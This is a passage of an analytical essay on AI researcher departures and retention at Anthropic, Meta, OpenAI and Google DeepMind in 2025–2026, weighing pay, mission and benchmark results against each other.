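Researchers also told Axios that they care about computing power, influence over what their company builds, and freedom to pursue the technical approach they believe in. Noam Brown's choice of OpenAI shows that these can outweigh money. They can also lead to money later, because a researcher with enough chips is more likely to produce results that attract another offer.

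Google has more computing power than almost anyone, so a general shortage of chips cannot explain why people leave DeepMind. But researchers care about the share their own project gets, and a company that concentrates its chips on one main model may have little left for someone who wants to try a different approach.

Some of DeepMind's longest-serving staff now have a different kind of job from the one they wanted. A former engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and was then "asked to build products for Google". DeepMind also made research harder to publish, and Hurd pointed out that DeepMind's position worsened at about the same time.

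This explains why some researchers leave to found research companies better than it explains why others leave. At least 60 per cent of those who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which all build commercial products and keep secrets too. Many of them evidently did not object to product work itself. They may have preferred to do it at a company that seemed to be winning, or for shares that might still multiply in value.

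The wish to work at a leading company is hard to separate from the other motives, because success brings money, computing power and good colleagues. But being at a leading company also appeals to researchers in itself. A recruiter of technology executives told Axios that researchers move partly for money and partly out of "some ego about changing the world". People who think one company may soon build technology that transforms the economy have good reason to care which company they work for.

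Exhaustion also plays a part, at least for founders. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left the start-up in 2026 because the role was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Days after she left, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. An established developer can offer a narrower job than running a company, along with far more chips and an important problem to work on. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these counted, even when a researcher clearly states a reason for leaving.

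Money and the wish to be at a leading company are the best supported of these motives, because people named them and the destinations of those who left are consistent with them. Publishing freedom and exhaustion probably decide some individual cases, but neither would explain why so many people went to Anthropic.

### How Anthropic keeps its researchers

In the summer of 2025, when Meta was reportedly offering some researchers $100 million, Anthropic refused to match the offers made to its staff. Dario Amodei explained on a podcast that Anthropic assigns each new employee a level and does not negotiate it. He said a person should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg had thrown a dart and happened to hit their name (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*).

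Amodei presented this as a matter of fairness, but it can also save money. Imagine 100 equally skilled researchers who earn $2 million a year each, and a competitor that offers five of them $10 million. Matching those five offers would cost an extra $40 million a year. The other 95 would then know that an outside offer could get them a raise, and if they all obtained the same offer, the extra cost would reach $800 million a year. By refusing to match, the company risks losing five people but doesn't encourage the rest to seek offers as a way to get a raise.

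The policy is riskier when researchers differ greatly in ability. If one of those five were worth far more than the others, fixed pay levels could lead the company to lose the person it most needed to keep.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that many of his employees had turned Meta down, that some would not even talk to Zuckerberg, and that Meta had hired far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies. He gave no figures and had an obvious interest in making his staff sound loyal. Meta had by then hired at least seven people from OpenAI, but OpenAI was larger, so Meta had more people to approach there. OpenAI's Sam Altman also said that none of his best people had accepted Meta's offers.

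Amodei also argued that Meta's offers would attract the wrong people, because money cannot buy commitment to a company's mission. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and it tries to hire people who share that aim. Every candidate has a culture interview. According to SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), interviewers must have worked at the company for at least 30 days and completed several stages of training. Nick Lewis, who leads recruitment for Anthropic's sales and related teams, said that the company turns away even excellent candidates who do not identify with the mission.

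SignalFire also reported that 88 per cent of people offered a technical job at Anthropic accepted. SignalFire wrote the article with Lewis, so it is partly an advertisement for the company. The rate also counts only people who had already passed the culture interview and still wanted the job.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives a more independent account of the interview. Candidates talk about a moral dilemma they have faced and how they dealt with it. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script, which could explain the difference.

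Two other former employees told Axios that the question about worthless shares was added later. Posts on Blind, a website where employees write anonymously about their companies, suggest that Anthropic was asking it by 2025. According to Daniela Amodei, the culture interview has existed since the company's first day.

The question is a weak test of commitment because candidates can easily guess the answer Anthropic wants. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. One person wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would be unhappy if the shares became worthless, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. If such answers count against people, the interview may exclude honest candidates who care about money and admit others who hide it.

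Fixed offers could better filter out candidates who mainly want the most money, since they can bargain elsewhere. But this works only while Anthropic is the less lucrative choice. Once candidates expect its shares to rise sharply, its fixed offer may still be their most lucrative one.

Amodei also spends a lot of time on the people who have already joined. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his February 2026 estimate that a third or even 40 per cent of his working time goes to the company's culture. Every two weeks he talks to the staff for an hour from a three- or four-page document, covering anything from product strategy to international politics, and answers questions. He says he tries to be open about the company's problems and to avoid corporate language. Lewis described similar openness elsewhere in the company, such as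 detailed reviews of failed experiments.

By August 2026 Amodei reportedly doubted that these methods were enough. A source told Axios that he worried newer employees were joining for the money rather than for the right reasons. This account is second-hand, but it is more informative than Amodei's public praise of his staff because it does not flatter the company.

### Mission or rising share value?

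Anthropic's employees had a strong financial reason to stay. The company was valued at $61.5 billion when Amodei refused to match Meta's offers in 2025, $380 billion in February 2026, and $1.5 trillion when it went public that November. Its valuation rose 24-fold in 15 months, though each share gained less because Anthropic also issued new shares.

Someone who held $5 million of Anthropic shares in August 2025 and turned down $100 million from Meta needed the shares to rise 20-fold to match the offer. In hindsight, refusing may have cost them little or nothing, but nobody could count on such a rise at the time, so they probably had another reason to stay. Someone who already held $50 million of shares needed them only to double, and could have refused Meta purely for the money. Amodei did not disclose how much stock the people who refused already owned.

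Rising share value is unlikely to be the whole explanation for Anthropic's retention, because OpenAI kept fewer of its people even though its value was also rising quickly and its employees also held pre-IPO equity. The difference may reflect a shared mission, but it could also come from better management, or from trust among people who had known one another before they joined a very small company.

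The mission probably mattered more to early employees, who joined before anyone could expect such wealth, than to those who joined in 2026. If people who believe in the mission stay and build better models, the company's shares can rise in value, which gives other employees a reason to stay too.

Anthropic's records of who has left and how many unvested shares each employee held could separate the two explanations. If money keeps people there, employees with the most unvested shares should leave least often, and departures should jump when a large grant finishes vesting. If the mission matters more, employees in similar jobs should leave at similar rates, regardless of how many unvested shares they hold.

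In February 2026, while its value was rising, Anthropic dropped its safety policy's pledge to stop training models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. This may have given some employees who stayed for the mission a reason to leave, but not those who stayed for the shares. If more of the mission-driven employees left, that would be evidence that the mission had been keeping them at the company, though many may have accepted Anthropic's argument that competition and a lack of regulation made the change necessary.

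Anthropic's stock-market listing will be another test of why employees stay, because they will become free to sell more of their shares. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was considering unusually long lock-ups, the periods after a listing when existing shareholders may not sell. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes an amended filing that lists later dates when additional restricted shares may become eligible for sale. If many people resign soon after those dates, money was probably keeping them.

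Departures after a share sale are ambiguous, however, because people who have become rich can afford to retire or start a company even if they believed in the mission. Departures to a better-paying competitor would be more telling. A long fall in Anthropic's share price while competitors' shares rose would be an even harder test, because staying would cost employees money.

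## Did Meta's hiring campaign work?

In the summer of 2025, Meta hired a new AI research team, paying more than any company had before. It already had plenty of money and chips but lacked a competitive model, so its campaign is the clearest test so far of whether a company can return to the frontier by hiring a new team.

Meta's problem was Llama 4, a family of models it released in April 2025 for anyone to download. Critics widely panned the models, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). Meta later admitted that it had raised its published test scores by using special versions that it never released to the public. Critics also alleged that the training data contained answers to test questions, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

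Meta repeatedly postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and had no reasoning model when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba all had one. Fortune (2025) adds that competitors had hired away important Llama researchers. Meta was planning to spend $64–72 billion on data centres in 2025, compared with total capital spending of $28 billion in 2023.

### The Scale AI deal and the new laboratory

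Zuckerberg first tried to buy companies, including Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and the search start-up Perplexity AI, but they turned him down. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data for most of the leading developers, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) treats the investment as a way to get Wang and the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation team. Meta also spent more than $1 billion to buy out the venture fund of Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both joined Meta. Meta still owns the Scale stake, so the real price of hiring Wang was the amount it paid above the stake's value, which outsiders cannot easily work out.

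Wang had built a data company but had never led the training of a frontier model, and his job was to recruit and manage people who had. Palazzolo and Huang reported in *What Zuckerberg’s New AI Team is Good At* that by early July Meta had hired two executives and 14 researchers, mostly from OpenAI.

In a memo on 30 June Zuckerberg put all of Meta's work on large models into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It took in the Llama teams, the product teams, the older research group FAIR and a new laboratory for the next generation of models, which became TBD Lab. Wang ran the division, and Friedman ran products and applied research. Zuckerberg wrote that he wanted to reach the frontier "in the next year or so", and he named 11 new researchers:

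| Previous employer | Researchers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu, Shengjia Zhao |
| Google DeepMind | Jack Rae, Pei Sun |
| Anthropic | Joel Pobar |
| Sesame, a voice start-up | Johan Schalkwyk |

Between them, the recruits had worked on nearly every stage of making a model. Rae had led pre-training for Gemini, Bansal had helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, Zhao had led OpenAI's work on synthetic data, and Pobar knew how to run finished models efficiently. People with knowledge of the matter told Fortune (2025) that Bi, Ren, Yu and Zhao signed with Meta on the same day. That was probably an advantage, since star analysts in Groysberg's research kept up their performance better when they moved with teammates.

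TBD Lab grew from about 50 people in September 2025 to about 100 by the following June. Its staff worked in a part of Meta's headquarters that required special badges, where Zuckerberg and Wang also had offices, according to Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI*. The organisation around the lab was less stable. Meta reshuffled it in August 2025, less than two months after the memo (Goldman, 2025, *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*). In March 2026, Meta set up a separate AI engineering unit that reported to the chief technology officer instead of Wang. Many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging his bets.

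### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It was Meta's first reasoning model and, unlike Llama, was not available to download. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave it a score of 52 on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge (*Muse Spark*, 2026). Only three models scored higher. The two leaders, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 57. Muse Spark was weak at programming but strong on medical questions, for which more than 1,000 physicians had helped prepare training data.

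Meta then released three improved versions in less than five months. The last came out on 2 September, six days before Meta launched the Muse assistant, an agent that can send emails and shop online for its user. In October came Muse Wonder and the more powerful Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls their performance on personal and professional tasks state of the art. These are the scores beside the leaders':

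| Date (2026) | Meta's model | Score | Highest-scoring model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | 57 | 5 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 9 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 7 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3, preview version | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 4 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 2 |
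| November | Muse Wonder | 44 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 21 |

Artificial Analysis changed its tests several times that year, so scores from different months are not comparable. On the index in use by July, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reports a score of only 43 for the original Muse Spark and 51 for GPT-5.4. On those tests, Meta had been eight points behind OpenAI in April, not five. Muse Spark 1.1 matched GPT-5.4 in July, so Meta was at least three months behind.

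In September, 14 months after Zuckerberg's memo, Artificial Analysis announced in *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) that Meta had reached the frontier. Meta's October result was better still, putting it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Chen, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, 2026).

The 21-point gap in November is for a different model from the one measured in October. The score of 44 in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) is for the standard Muse Wonder, whereas the October score is for Muse Wonder Full, which Meta offers only to subscribers to its programming tool. Anthropic had also just released a better model. The index has become harder since September, which lowers everyone's scores. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 then and now scores 37, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* page. But harder tests are probably not the main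 reason for the wider gap, because the tests were already harder in October, when Muse Wonder Full scored 56 and came within two points of the leader. The standard Muse Wonder is clearly behind the best models, but we can't tell from its score how far behind Muse Wonder Full now is.

Llama 4 was much further behind than any of these models. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Llama 4 Maverick, the stronger of the two Llama 4 models at release, scored 14 on the index the company used in August 2026, while Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57. The leader, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In 16 months, Meta had closed 43 of the 49 points between Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 5. The 49-point gap exaggerates how far behind Llama 4 was at release, because Claude Opus 5 is more than a year newer. Even so, Meta had gone from having no reasoning model to trailing the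 leader by six points.

### How many recruits stayed?

In August 2026 Jiahui Yu announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company. *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (智东西, 2026) looked back at the 11 researchers in Zuckerberg's memo and mentioned no other departures among them. On that evidence, all 11 were still at Meta after a year, and ten remained six weeks later. These numbers are upper limits, since someone may have left quietly.

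SignalFire found that 64 per cent of new employees across Meta stay for two years, which implies that about 80 per cent, or nine out of 11, stay for one. Retention among the famous recruits was at least that high, as might be expected of people with so many unvested shares. But one of the most important, Shengjia Zhao, reportedly threatened to return to OpenAI within weeks of joining and signed the paperwork, after which Meta gave him the title of chief AI scientist (The Decoder, 2025). Meta said that Zhao had held a leading role from the start.

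Recruits whom the memo did not name left sooner:

| Recruit | Joined | Left | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avi Verma, Ethan Knight | Summer 2025 | August 2025, after less than a month | OpenAI |
| Ruoming Pang, from Apple | July 2025 | After seven months | OpenAI |
| Andrew Tulloch, from Thinking Machines Lab | October 2025 | September 2026 | Reportedly Anthropic |
| Bo Li, Dawn Song, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues, from Virtue AI | June 2026 | After about three months | Dismissed by Meta |

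Albergotti's report of Tulloch's exit relied on one unnamed person. The Wall Street Journal then confirmed it with its own sources, who said Tulloch was going to Anthropic, according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026) reports that Tulloch told colleagues he was leaving but did not say where he was going. His exit is well supported, but his destination is less so because neither company had confirmed the move at the time.

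Meta sometimes misjudged whom to hire, as with the Virtue AI group, who specialised in AI safety. Meta said it had recruited them to help keep its products reliable for billions of users, but then let them go. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying, "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned." *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속* (전, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a clash of working styles.

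Meta has had to keep recruiting. It hired five founding members of Thinking Machines Lab in spring 2026 and Luke Metz, a well-known researcher from OpenAI, in August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Three people who had organised OpenAI's supply of computing power joined in April, but by July one had quit over the culture of Meta's infrastructure group.

### The people who were already there

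The campaign was hard on many of Meta's existing staff. Business Insider found that at least eight people left the superintelligence division in its first two months, and Gizmodo notes that some of them had worked at Meta for years before they went to OpenAI. They had just seen newcomers receive packages worth many times their own, an obvious reason for resentment. Dario Amodei refused to match outside offers at Anthropic to avoid this problem. But nobody has shown that pay caused these exits, and Meta described some departures as normal.

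Zuckerberg's reorganisation also placed FAIR, the research group that Yann LeCun had built, in a division run by Wang. In November, Fortune (2025) wrote about LeCun's reported plan to leave, and he later started his own company. Pay is unlikely to explain his departure, since he had long doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI and Meta was now focusing its AI work on them.

In May 2026, during a round of layoffs, Meta assigned about 3,000 of the engineers it kept, including 70 per cent of its recent graduates, to create training tasks full time. Each task gives a model a realistic piece of office or programming work, software to do it with and an automatic way to check the result. Meta also began to record employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements, because recordings of real work make the tasks more realistic. After protests, it strengthened privacy protections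 and let employees pause the tracking for half an hour. Kan and colleagues regard this supply of data as one of Meta's most underrated advantages. Thousands of ordinary employees supplied the data, though the founder of a data company led the effort.

### A rescue or an expensive catch-up?

Supporters can point out that money and chips had not been enough before the campaign. Meta was already one of the world's largest buyers of computing power when it produced Llama 4. Nine months after founding the new division, it had a competitive model. Russ Salakhutdinov, a former vice-president of AI research at Meta, told Ars Technica that TBD Lab had achieved a very impressive amount in a short time.

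Investors seemed pleased with Muse Spark. Meta's shares rose 6 per cent on the day it came out, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Meta was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the rise added roughly $90 billion, or six times what it paid for its Scale stake. One day's trading is weak evidence of lasting value, but the gain helps explain why Zuckerberg could regard the campaign as cheap.

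Meta also says that its new methods match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. If so, better ideas must have contributed, since extra chips would not make training more efficient. The estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 implies a gain of about 2.5 times a year, so a tenfold gain in a year is fast. But Llama 4 was easy to beat. A company that starts behind can improve quickly by adopting what its competitors already do, and people who had just left those competitors were well placed to help.

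Meta's old team also deserves part of the credit for Muse Spark. Meta said that it had rebuilt its methods from the ground up, but people familiar with the project told Ars Technica that the model used some code and data from Llama 4 and that an attempt to write entirely new training software had run into difficulties.

Chinese developers provide the best evidence that Meta paid too much for its place. In July Muse Spark 1.1 tied with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. In August Muse Spark 1.2 scored 54 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 57 (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.2*, 2026). In September the public version of Muse Spark 1.3 beat GLM-5.3 by one point. These Chinese companies have far fewer chips and did not pay $14.3 billion to bring in a chief AI officer. They do have excellent researchers, so the comparison does not show that talent is unimportant, but it suggests that a company could get within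 a few points of the leaders for much less than Meta spent.

Kan and colleagues, who are optimistic about Meta, think its rate of improvement matters more than its position. They expected it to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic no earlier than the end of 2026, and in July they had no plans to use Muse Spark 1.1 for any of their own work. Muse Wonder Full came close to matching OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in October, but both companies released better models the following month. A former employee told Ars Technica that Meta had set "a pretty low bar" for Muse Spark.

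Nobody can separate the effect of the recruits from that of everything else Meta changed. The company plans to spend more than $600 billion in the United States over three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). Kan and colleagues project that by the end of 2026 it will have more computing power for AI than either OpenAI or Anthropic, although it will use much of this to select posts and advertisements for users. Meta also gained a new source of training data and a chief executive who sat among the researchers. The recruits are a slightly likelier explanation for the first model, Muse Spark, because Meta designed it to be small and was still building many of its largest data centres. The chips matter more for later models. Computing power also helped to attract the recruits, so even Meta could not say exactly how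 much each contributed.

The campaign probably rescued Meta's failing effort faster than its old organisation could have, but it has not put Meta in the lead. For a company that earns more than $60 billion a year and fears depending on its rivals' models, a place just behind the leaders may still be worth the price.

### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI lost seven of the 11 researchers in Zuckerberg's memo. Sam Altman told staff that the company was reconsidering pay and that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", according to Semafor. OpenAI also used bonuses that August to keep staff, and it hired back people who had left, including Verma, Knight and Pang from Meta. In January 2026 it rehired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz from Thinking Machines Lab, Fortune (2026) reports. By the end of August, Zoph had left for Google and Metz for Meta.

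OpenAI's models stayed near the top throughout. OpenAI shared first place on the Intelligence Index in April 2026, was one point behind the leader in July and had the second-best model in November. Meta, which had hired away some of OpenAI's researchers, did briefly catch up. Its public model tied with OpenAI's in September, and its Muse Wonder Full beat GPT-6 Astra in October.

This record shows that OpenAI's progress did not collapse, though it may have slowed. Anthropic, which lost only one of the 11, went from four points behind OpenAI in April to one point ahead by July. The departures may have contributed to that reversal, but Anthropic's models were improving quickly for other reasons, and OpenAI could draw replacements from its roughly 4,000 employees.

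## Did departures set Google back?

Google lost several of its best-known researchers in the summer of 2026, a few months after its models had shared first place. Its models fell behind that year, but the decline began before the first of those researchers left. By the end of September, Google was back among the top three developers.

### From first place to a cancelled model

Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Gemini 3 outperformed every competing model when Google released it in late 2025. OpenAI declared a "code red", as Google had done over ChatGPT three years earlier. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was still tied for first on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

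In May Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised it for June. Google missed that date and another in mid-July, and Nolan counts three missed deadlines by August. Meanwhile it released only its smaller, cheaper Flash models. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that the best of them ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese developers. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out.

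The departures came during this delay. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI and John Jumper left for Anthropic within one week in June. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize with Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic. Of the four, Shazeer had done the work most clearly tied to Gemini.

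On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and Gemini's development, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). The same day Google announced that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving after 27 years. He founded a company, Discovery Loop, with three other Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le.

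Hassabis' change of role may have made less difference to Gemini than the headlines suggested. Kavukcuoglu had joined DeepMind in 2012, before Google bought it, and had moved to California in 2025 to be closer to Google's leadership, according to موريس (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, a Financial Times interview published in Arabic. One engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Another had never seen him walk around the Gemini team's part of the office. Google disputed this, saying that he was present and covered both London and California hours. If the engineers are right, someone other than Hassabis was already running Gemini, and Google kept that person.

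### Did the lag or the exits come first?

Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, about a year before Shazeer and Jumper left. Google was then focused on protecting its search traffic and competing with ChatGPT, while its rivals worked on coding and on agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Coding turned out to matter to more than programmers, because Anthropic and OpenAI built general office assistants on the same technology. "They dropped the ball a little bit," the engineer said. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in both coding and agents.

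All three sources were anonymous and only one gave a date, but test results support the idea that the weakness was old. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's new model scored 57 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of agents, 53 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. That puts the older model, released months before the June exits, at about 4 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, since developers keep improving their models on this kind of test, but Gemini 3.1 Pro plainly had a serious weakness while Shazeer was still at Google.

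Google neglected coding while Shazeer co-led Gemini, Dean was chief scientist and Hassabis ran DeepMind, so having all three did not prevent the mistake. Nobody outside the company knows who made that decision or whether any of them argued against it.

There is also good evidence that falling behind drove people out. Employees told Nolan that people left partly because they were frustrated with Google's position. Catching up was also exhausting. One engineer, who had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time, said that people burn out when every week is a crisis. Some people left for other reasons, including a safety researcher who resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon.

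Low morale then seems to have slowed the work further. Some company sources blamed it for part of Gemini 3.5 Pro's delay, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. So the lag probably encouraged people to leave, and their leaving probably made it harder to catch up. The exits don't easily explain the missed June deadline, because a model due within weeks should already have been through most of its training. Shazeer's departure could have affected the later dates more, though people who are about to resign may lose interest some weeks before they announce it.

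Shazeer's career is a better argument for the importance of one person, but one departure and one return are too few to separate his influence from everything else that changed at Google during the same period. Google fell behind after he left in 2021, brought him back in August 2024 and had the leading model by the end of 2025. It then lost the lead again while he was still there.

### How Google replied

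Google's leaders denied that the exits had done serious harm. At the Cannes advertising festival in June, Hassabis said that DeepMind still had the broadest group of researchers in the industry, according to AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026). According to the article's headline, he also credited Google with nine-tenths of the breakthroughs in modern AI. That record is less reassuring than it sounds because the departures include Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, and Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold.

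A spokesperson told Nolan that people regularly move between technology companies. In his August memo, Pichai pointed to Google's "amazing talent, world-class compute" and the reach of its products. But one engineer said Google was paying large bonuses to keep some of its staff, which suggests it did not think everyone was easy to replace.

Kavukcuoglu repeated the argument to the Financial Times in November, by which time he could point to results. He said that well-known researchers' exits matter and attract attention but are common in AI, and that Google's operations had not suffered.

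### How good is Gemini 4?

Google unveiled the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September, eight weeks after the reorganisation. Three more followed by mid-November: Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Artificial Analysis scored three of the four as follows:

| Model | Result published (2026) | Score | Compared with rivals | Access at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September | 53 | Level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Selected users |
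| Carbon | 28 October | 59 | First, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 | Selected users |
| Neon | 18 November | 61 | Third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Public |

Argon's score comes from an older version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives it a score of 50 on the version used for the other two, so Carbon improved on it by nine points in four weeks. Before Argon, Google's best available model was 12 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

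Google also overcame much of its weakness in coding. In October, Carbon ranked second on a separate index of programming agents, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts Neon one point ahead of both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 on that index, at roughly half their cost per task or less.

Google's recovery may not have been complete. According to Mills, Bloomberg reported that some Google employees found Argon disappointing in internal tests, which Google denied. Argon also drew level with OpenAI when OpenAI was holding back a newer model, a successor to GPT-6 Astra that it had just cancelled because of security problems. Carbon then gave Google the overall lead, but three weeks later OpenAI and Anthropic both had better models.

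Argon also did well on outside tests other than the Intelligence Index. It led the Vals Index by 1.9 points, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an article on an automated news site. Google was clearly competitive again, whether or not it was ahead in a given week. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and its chance of regaining the lead had dropped to zero. Gemini researchers pinned the report up at their desks as motivation, according to 财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026), and later demanded a retraction.

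### What the quick recovery proves

Carbon reached first place about four months after Shazeer and Jumper left, so Google was able to build a leading model without them. A strict version of Kremer's O-ring theory, in which losing any essential person ruins the product, therefore does not fit Google in 2026.

But the people who left may have helped to make Gemini 4. Google said it had begun training the model by early August, and Hassabis mentioned it by name in the memo announcing his new role. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that Google had identified the right investments and made the right bets six or seven months earlier. That would have been April or May, when Shazeer still co-led Gemini and Dean was still chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu meant that the recovery had not happened overnight, but his dates also suggest that the people who left contributed to it.

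Given the same dates, the reorganisation deserves only limited credit. A new chain of command could have sped up decisions and moved chips between teams, but it could hardly have produced a new generation of models in eight weeks.

The jump from Argon to Carbon is better evidence that the remaining staff were strong, because they presumably did at least some of that work after June. Google still had the departed researchers' code, experimental records and former colleagues. But it may have been developing the two models side by side since the spring. Kavukcuoglu also attributed part of the progress to AI systems that help improve their successors. If he is right, even the progress made after June was not entirely due to the people who stayed.

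A moderate loss could also be hard to see. Azoulay and colleagues found a slowdown of 5 to 8 per cent after eminent academics died, and one of that size would be easy to miss when models improve by nine points in a month. Gemini 4 might have come out earlier, or scored a few points higher, if everyone had stayed.

The next generation of Gemini, the first designed entirely after the August departures, will be a fairer test. It would appear in the second half of 2027 if Google repeats the gap of nearly a year between Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. If it falls behind even though Google has plenty of chips, the case that the researchers who left mattered will be much stronger. If it leads, Google will have shown that it can replace them, though perhaps only by hiring other elite researchers.

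### What did investors think?

Alphabet's share price fell sharply around both sets of departures. On Monday 22 June, the first trading day after the week in which Shazeer and Jumper announced their moves, it was down more than 7 per cent at one point during trading. 财联社's *OpenAI、Anthropic左右开弓挖人 谷歌遭遇近一年最惨一跌* (2026) called it the company's worst day in nearly a year and presented Jumper's exit as the immediate cause. On 5 August the shares fell by around 5 per cent.

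These falls are far too large to be the value of the people who left. In October Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a day after its shares had fallen more than 10 per cent in late trading, which implies that it was worth roughly $5 trillion. A 6 per cent fall from that value is $300 billion, more than 100 times the reported price of the Character.AI deal that brought Shazeer back to Google. If investors had thought that he and Jumper were worth $300 billion to Google, the company should have offered them tens of billions to stay.

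Investors more likely treated the exits as a sign that Google was falling behind, because senior researchers know how its unreleased models are performing. Suppose investors see a 20 per cent chance that Google has fallen seriously behind, which would make it worth 30 per cent less. If two resignations raise that chance to 40 per cent, the share price should fall by about 6 per cent, even if Google can replace both people immediately.

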